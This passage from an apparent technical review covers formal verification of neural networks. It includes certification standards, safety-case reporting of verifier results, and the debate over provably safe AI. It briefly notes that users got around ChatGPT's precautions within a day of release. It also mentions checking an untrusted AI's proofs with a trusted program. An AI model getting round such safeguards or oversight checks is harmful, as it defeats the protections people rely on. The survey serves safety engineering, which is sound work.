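The local properties were verified in two steps, first by abstract interpretation, a family of methods that includes bound propagation, and then by a search for counterexamples using simulation. This combination settles more properties than either step alone, but it can still leave some open. For example, if the first step proves 420 of 500 properties and the second refutes 30, the other 50 have neither a proof nor a counterexample. Counting them as proved because the simulations found nothing would treat a test as a proof. Under DO-333, they would need further verification.

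EASA's summary supports the claim that formal methods can contribute to certification. It does not include how many properties the tools proved or how many remained open, so it gives no coverage figure that another project could use.

Collins also contributed three versions of the estimator to VNN-COMP as test problems, with different numbers of filters and input sizes. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) explains that the company wanted to give tool developers a realistic aviation case. Airbus has a similar interest. Ducoffe, Povéda and colleagues (2024) studied networks that replace slow engineering simulations, for example in structural analysis, and describe verification as the next critical step towards certifying them.

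### Standards for cars and for AI in general

ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, is the international standard closest to this subject. It gives a methodology for selecting, applying and managing formal methods that prove robustness properties of neural networks. It does not include a scheme for qualifying tools, so a user who follows it still needs something like DO-330 to justify trust in a particular verifier.

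ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers AI systems in road vehicles and builds on ISO 26262, the main standard for the safety of a car's electronics. ISO 26262 requires users of a software tool to record its version, its configuration, its purpose and the environment it runs in. As in aviation, the seed and time limit fit under the configuration, but the rules are general and set no values for them.

ISO 26262 then classifies the tool by whether a malfunction could introduce an error or fail to detect one, and by how likely someone is to notice the malfunction. Any verifier whose answers count as safety evidence meets the first condition. The tool needs no qualification if other checks would almost certainly expose the malfunction. If an engineer accepts a bare "verified" answer and nothing else would reveal a mistake, the tool falls in the strictest of three classes.

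## How a safety case should report verification results

Qualifying a verifier determines whether engineers may use its answers as evidence. They still need a *safety case* to argue from those answers to a conclusion about safety.

### Claims, evidence and doubts

In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) describe a safety case as a tree. The claim about the system is at the top, each step of the argument supports a claim with more specific ones, and the lowest claims rest on evidence such as test records or proofs. They want every step to end up deductive, so that the claim it supports must be true if the more specific claims are.

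In their running example, random tests support a claim of reliability. The test process is sound if the method of judging outcomes is right, the procedure is right, and the tested software is the software in use. This follows only if nothing else can spoil the tests, so the argument needs a further claim to that effect, with its own evidence. An argument from neural network verification has much the same shape:

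- The property file expresses the requirement that the engineers had in mind.
- The verifier's "verified" answers are true.
- The network that the verifier checked behaves like the deployed one, including its rounding.
- No other gap separates the answers from the claim.

A *defeater* is a reason to doubt the argument. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a valid counterexample. An undercutting defeater removes the support for the claim, though the claim may still be true. The pooling fault in auto_LiRPA was an undercutting defeater for any proof that relied on the faulty code. Bloomfield and Rushby ask engineers to search for defeaters, record them, and make a conscious decision about any remaining doubt.

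Some engineers measure confidence in a safety case by counting how many defeaters (doubts about the case) they have resolved. If they have resolved 9 out of 12, they write 9|12. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) points out that this method does not define how much confidence each resolved doubt adds. A case would score 9|12 even if the nine resolved doubts were about spelling mistakes and the three open ones were about known verifier bugs.

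Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to ask how well the evidence separates a claim from its opposite. One measure they recommend, for evidence e and claim c, is

W = [P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)].

Suppose a verifier reports "verified" for 80% of true properties and 1% of false ones. A "verified" answer then has a weight of (0.80 − 0.01)/(0.80 + 0.01), or about 0.98. If a program always prints "verified", its answer has a weight of zero. An "unknown" can count against a property. If the verifier times out on 10% of true properties and 30% of false ones, an "unknown" from a timeout has a weight of −0.5. These probabilities are hard to estimate, and Bloomfield and Rushby usually settle for "low", "medium" or "high".

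AMLAS, a method that Richard Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published in 2021, structures the safety case for a machine-learned component in six stages: the scope of the case, the component's safety requirements, the data, the training, the verification and the deployment. A verifier's results support the verification stage, but they are of little use if the engineers chose the wrong safety requirement or if the deployed camera differs from the one that produced the data.

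### An example with 1,000 inputs

Suppose a developer wants to claim that a traffic-sign classifier is robust to small pixel changes. An engineer draws 1,000 images at random from recordings of the intended use and runs a sound verifier on each for up to 600 seconds. The verifier returns 720 as verified, 130 as falsified and 150 as unknown. An image that the network misclassifies without any change counts as falsified.

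At least 720 of the images are robust and at least 130 are not, so the robust share of the sample lies between 72% and 87%.

The developer cares about all the images the classifier will meet, not just these 1,000. Since every verified image is robust, the share of the population that the verifier could prove is at most the robust share. A 95% one-sided lower limit on the provable share is therefore also a lower limit on the robust share:

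0.72 − 1.645 × √(0.72 × 0.28 / 1,000) = 0.697, or about 70%.

The same calculation on the 130 falsified images gives an upper limit of about 89%. With 10,000 images and the same proportions, the lower limit would rise to 71.3%, but more sampling can't close the 15-point gap left by the unknown answers.

The headline figure depends on what the developer does with the unknowns:

| Treatment of the 150 unknowns | Reported robust share | When the figure is right |
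|---|---|---|
| Count them as unsafe | 720 of 1,000 = 72% | Always right as a minimum for the sample |
| Count them as safe | 870 of 1,000 = 87% | Only if all 150 are robust |
| Drop them | 720 of 850 = 85% | Only if they are robust as often as the rest |

Dropping the unknowns can bias the reported rate, because verifiers tend to time out on hard inputs, some of which lie close to a counterexample. It also raises the rate when the verifier finds fewer counterexamples. If the verifier had timed out on 100 of the 130 falsified images, the developer could report 720 of 750 images verified, or 96%, for the same network.

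How timeouts are counted can reverse a comparison. In the earlier comparison of two CIFAR-10 classifiers from Ladner and colleagues, the standard one scores higher than the wider one if timeouts count as unsafe, but lower if they count as safe. With timeouts excluded, the two score almost the same, at 70.7% and 70.4%.

A safety case should use the first treatment for its claim and publish the other counts beside it.

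### Allowing for errors in the verifier

So far the verifier has been sound. Suppose instead that it has a chance q of reporting "verified" when the property is false. It would pass n independent tests without such an error with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper limit on q:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If a verifier produces no false proofs in n relevant tests, the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate of false proofs is about 3/n, where the 3 approximates the natural logarithm of 20. After 300 such tests, the limit is 1%. A test is relevant only if the property is false, the quick search misses the counterexample, the network has the same kinds of layers as the real one, and the verifier has enough time to complete a false proof.

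A 1% limit does little for a single critical claim. Suppose engineers think there is a 10% chance that a collision-avoidance property is false, and the verifier proves 80% of true properties. After a "verified" answer, the chance that the property is false is up to

(0.1 × 0.01) / (0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.14%, or about 1 in 720.

Getting this figure below one in a million would take more than 400,000 relevant tests without an error, whereas *SoundnessBench* has 206 planted counterexamples. A certificate that passes an independent check is a more realistic way to support such a claim than further testing.

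A claim about a share loses much less. If r is the robust share and v the share that the verifier reports as verified, false answers make up at most q(1 − r) of all inputs. So v ≤ r + q(1 − r), which gives

r ≥ (v − q)/(1 − q).

With v at its lower limit of 69.7% and q at 1%, r is at least 69.4%. Either limit could be wrong, so we can have only 90% confidence that both hold. Using 97.5% limits for each restores 95% confidence overall and lowers the bound on r to 68.8%.

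That loss is small only if errors occur independently across inputs, but the faults described earlier tended to affect whole networks. If such a fault affects the traffic-sign classifier, all 720 proofs may be worthless. For faults of this kind, the tests put an upper limit on the probability that the network is affected, so the relevant n is the number of networks tested, not the number of inputs.

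Other parts of the safety case add their own doubts. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined part of an argument that an AI model could not help with cyberattacks. It had seven components, all of which had to hold. If the components are independent, 95% confidence in each gives only about 70% confidence in the whole, and reaching 95% overall requires about 99.3% in each (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). Barrett and colleagues suggest that several different arguments for the same claim might give more confidence.

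They also separate the probability in a claim from confidence in the argument for it. A forecaster may predict sunshine and also know that such forecasts are wrong one time in 20. In the traffic-sign example, "at least 69% of images are robust" is the claim, 95% is the confidence that accounts for sampling error, and doubt about the property file is separate from both. Multiplying them into one number would hide which doubt an engineer could reduce. Bloomfield and Rushby later argued that no single measurement can capture confidence, according to *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024).

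### What to report

A reader needs enough detail to repeat the runs and to tell which answers a later bug report affects.

| Report | Reason |
|---|---|
| The property in words, the property file and the input region | The proof covers nothing outside the region, and the file may not match the words |
| A fingerprint (hash) of the network file, and the deployed software, precision and hardware | File conversion and rounding can change the network's behaviour |
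| The verifier's exact commit, the versions of its solvers and libraries, all settings and the hardware | A version number alone does not identify what ran |
| Every seed and the number of runs per input, including runs without an answer | Repeated runs give a faulty verifier more chances to report a false "verified" |
| The time limit, and whether the engineers fixed it beforehand | The ranking of two networks or tools can depend on the limit |
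| Counts of verified, falsified and unknown, with timeouts separate from crashes, early stops and unsupported networks | Each treatment of the unknowns gives a different headline |
| The number of answers after, say, 1, 10, 100 and 600 seconds | A curve that is still rising suggests that more time would help |
| Any contradictions, and their causes | One valid counterexample to a "verified" answer casts doubt on the others |
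| The number of "verified" answers with a certificate that passed, and the checker's version | These answers do not depend on trust in the verifier |
| The action taken on unknown and falsified inputs | The system will meet inputs like them in use |

Settings can change a result more than the method being studied. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) at first measured a 27-fold advantage for running α,β-CROWN on two graphics cards. However, the single-card version had been enlarging its batches automatically, so the two versions were doing different amounts of work. Vorobyov and Ilyushin added a setting that makes both versions process the same number of cases per round.

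Fixing the time limit beforehand matters less for the lower limit than fixing the sample, because a longer run of a sound verifier can only add true proofs. A developer who sees 68% and extends the time limit until the figure reaches 72% has legitimately found more proofs. But choosing the time limit after seeing the curves could favour one of two networks. The sample has to be fixed beforehand because drawing new samples until one gives a good result would invalidate the 70% lower limit, even if every proof is correct.

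The yearly competition for software verifiers, SV-COMP, is a useful model. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)*, by Beyer and Strejček, describes how the organisers used separate programs in 2026 to check 229,118 *witnesses*, records that support a verifier's answer. Each task has an expected answer. The organisers freeze the tasks about two weeks before the training phase ends, exclude any task that changes afterwards from the scores, and archive packages for repeating the runs. VNN-COMP already publishes the commit of nearly every tool along with the result files, and Ladner and colleagues name compulsory proofs for "verified" answers as a longer-term goal.

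### What to do about the unknowns

The simplest step is to try a smaller region. Suppose the engineer reruns the 150 unknown images with ε halved and the verifier proves 90 of them. The 720 images already proved need no new run, because a proof for the larger region covers the smaller one. The developer can then claim 81% at half the original ε and 72% at the original ε.

A second option, described earlier, is to monitor the system in use and switch to a simpler controller when an input falls outside the proved boxes. This hardly works for photographs, because a new photograph will almost never lie within ε of one that the engineer verified. The monitor could instead run a quick test on each new image, such as Murray's comparison of the margin with L·ε plus a rounding allowance. Passing this test would show that the network's answer is stable near that image, but not that it is correct.

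The developer can also restrict where the classifier is used. Suppose 250 of the 1,000 images come from night driving, including 100 of the unknowns and 60 of the falsified images. In daylight the verifier proved 630 of 750, or 84%. The developer could limit the classifier to daylight, but would be choosing that restriction after seeing the results, and some split of the data will look good by chance. A fresh sample of daylight images would give a fair lower limit.

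With the original sample and no restriction, a claim could read:

> We ran the verifier on 1,000 images drawn at random from the recorded use, with the version, settings and single seed listed in the appendix. For 720 images, it proved that no change of up to 1/255 per colour value changes the network's correct classification. It found counterexamples for 130 and left 150 undecided after 600 seconds each. If the verifier is sound for this network and the proofs allow for the deployed system's rounding, then with 95% confidence at least 69% of images from that use are robust in this sense.

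The claim leaves out the word "safe".

### From a verified property to safety in use

Even if the verifier had proved all 1,000 images robust and supplied a certificate for each, the vehicle could still be unsafe.

The region a verifier checks may be much smaller than the disturbances the system will encounter. One VNN-COMP benchmark tests whether an indoor robot still recognises an object after its camera moves. Ladner and colleagues give a movement of a hundredth of a millimetre and a rotation of 0.00025 degrees as examples. A robot's camera will usually shake by more than that. Fog, glare and stickers on signs also change images in ways that a limit of 1/255 per colour value does not cover.

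A robustness result does not always show that the network's answers are correct either. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) uses a definition that only requires the network to keep the answer it gave on the original input, so a network that gives every sentence the same label would pass. The traffic-sign example avoids this by requiring the correct class, which means somebody has to label the images correctly.

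The sample may also stop representing the conditions in which the system is used. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, mention that people may drive more aggressively around autonomous vehicles once they get used to them, which would undermine a safety record from earlier years. Even if the network classifies correctly, the vehicle may not brake in time.

The 130 falsified images also don't imply a failure rate of 13%. A region can contain a vast number of images, of which the network may misclassify only a few, and the vehicle may see the same sign again a moment later. Estimating an accident rate requires evidence of how often harmful inputs occur and how the rest of the system handles them.

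Some properties come closer to safety because they concern what a system does over time. In a VNN-COMP benchmark called cersyve, each network file combines a controller, a model of how the controlled system moves, and a function that marks some states as safe. The verifier has to show that every marked state within set limits satisfies the safety constraint and that the controller never takes the system out of the marked states. But these tasks have only two to six state variables, and the proof applies to the real system only to the extent that the model of motion is accurate. In a related benchmark on drone stability, that model is a small neural network trained to approximate the physics, so a safety case would also need a limit on its error.

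### The case for quantitative guarantees, and its critics

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend this pattern to AI in general. In their proposal, a *world model* predicts the effects of the system's outputs, a *safety specification* defines acceptable effects, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. The guarantee may be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm.

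Dalrymple and colleagues mainly argue that testing cannot support high confidence against rare or hostile inputs. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its precautions within a day of release. Other fields moved from trial and error to theory. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better engineering theory later brought the rate below 0.4%. They also note that a million miles of driving without intervention suggests a failure rate below one per million miles. The rule above would give a higher 95% limit of three per million miles.

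In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark argues for banning artificial general intelligence that lacks quantitative safety bounds, much as the law bans medicines that lack them.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the landing software of the Perseverance Mars rover, but the proof covered only bugs in the code, and by one analysis software accounts for about 20% of the failure risk of Mars missions. Dickson also doubts that anyone can model the threats people worry about most. To prove that a DNA sequence is harmless, one might have to simulate a whole human body for years, but a leading simulation in 2022 covered only 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell.

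Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model has a chance of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a proof over n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. They add that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit. This is an advantage in a safety case because reviewers can challenge written assumptions. But the guaranteed probability can fall quickly. With ε at 0.1%, it is 37% after 1,000 steps.

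In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that formal verification only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the effort on working out the threats directly.

Another reply is that Dickson attacks a broader goal than the one proposed. A commenter on the essay points out that Dalrymple and colleagues propose DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain listed pathogens, a guarantee that does not require a simulated body. This protects against the listed pathogens but not against new ones.

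Steve Omohundro, one of the researchers whom Dickson criticises, replied in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that engineers should design systems to be verifiable, mainly to protect infrastructure such as cryptographic keys and the hardware that runs AI. An untrusted AI could also supply a design with a proof, which a simple trusted program would check before anyone used the design. Proof certificates for neural networks already work on that principle.

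A programmer answered that proving what a program does is feasible, but proving that it harms nothing else is a different task. A series of ordinary requests might trigger an unknown bug in somebody's database server. To rule this out, the specification would have to describe every system the program could reach, including its bugs. This objection doesn't apply to Omohundro's narrower aim, because the owner of a system can specify what must not happen to it.

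Omohundro also expected proofs to become much easier to find. AI provers trained on the Lean proof assistant's library were improving rapidly, and some experts expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026. Dickson had accepted that AI would help with proofs, but argued that modelling and specification are the harder work. Even a very strong prover needs an exact statement to prove, so better provers don't refute Dickson's argument.

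### The distance to frontier language models

The largest network in VNN-COMP 2026 is an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The vision transformers in the competition's CIFAR-10 benchmark, which share their basic design with language models, have at most 76,000. Hatfield-Dodds calls a model with a few billion parameters very small. A model with 3 billion parameters would be about 22 times as large as the image classifier and about 40,000 times as large as the largest of those transformers.

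Memory is one barrier to verifying frontier models. Vorobyov and Ilyushin computed bounds for a network with about a billion weights, using 26.8 GB on one graphics card or 13.5 GB on each of two. That network had only one hidden layer, which is the easy case. When they split deeper networks between cards in the same way, they had to use intervals for some of the inner layers, and the bounds on a six-layer network changed by more than 700. A second method kept the bounds identical and cut peak memory by 34% to 39% on wide networks, a much smaller reduction than frontier models would need.

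Attention, the operation at the centre of a transformer, is also harder to bound than a ReLU because it multiplies two uncertain numbers. Suppose q and k both lie between −1 and 1. Two planes that are never below the product qk are

q − k + 1 and k − q + 1.

At q = 1 and k = −1, the product is −1. The first plane gives 3 there and the second gives −1, which is exact. At q = −1 and k = 1, the first plane gives −1 and the second gives 3. Taking the lower of the two everywhere would give a tighter bound, but that bound isn't a plane, and the number of planes to track would grow exponentially through the network. Liu and colleagues rewrite the minimum as min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b), so that a verifier can apply its usual linear bounds for ReLUs.

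They tested this on ten models, including the compact language model TinyBERT, with 140 tasks each. The models judge whether a text is positive or negative, and the property to be verified is that this judgement stays the same when the numbers representing some of the words change slightly. Their method was more precise than the previous best on most tasks, but they still describe transformer verification as being at a very early stage.

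The properties that have been verified fall further short of what people want than the sizes of the verified networks do. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) points out that formal methods need a mathematical definition of correctness, and that if we had one, we would probably not need a neural network. Engineers can still define parts of correctness, such as robustness or monotonicity. Dalrymple and colleagues consider the requirement that a chatbot never gives harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and what happens next, people disagree about what counts as harm, and nobody can reliably determine what a model believes about its own advice.

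The two sentence classifiers in VNN-COMP are the closest to a working compromise. One recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, and the other recognises medical questions. The designers rephrased each sentence in several ways, had a language model turn each version into a list of 30 numbers, and took the smallest box that contains them all. The verifier checks that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. A verified classifier could screen the messages that reach a chatbot, but a rephrasing the designers did not think of may fall outside the box, and the proof does not cover anything the chatbot writes in reply.
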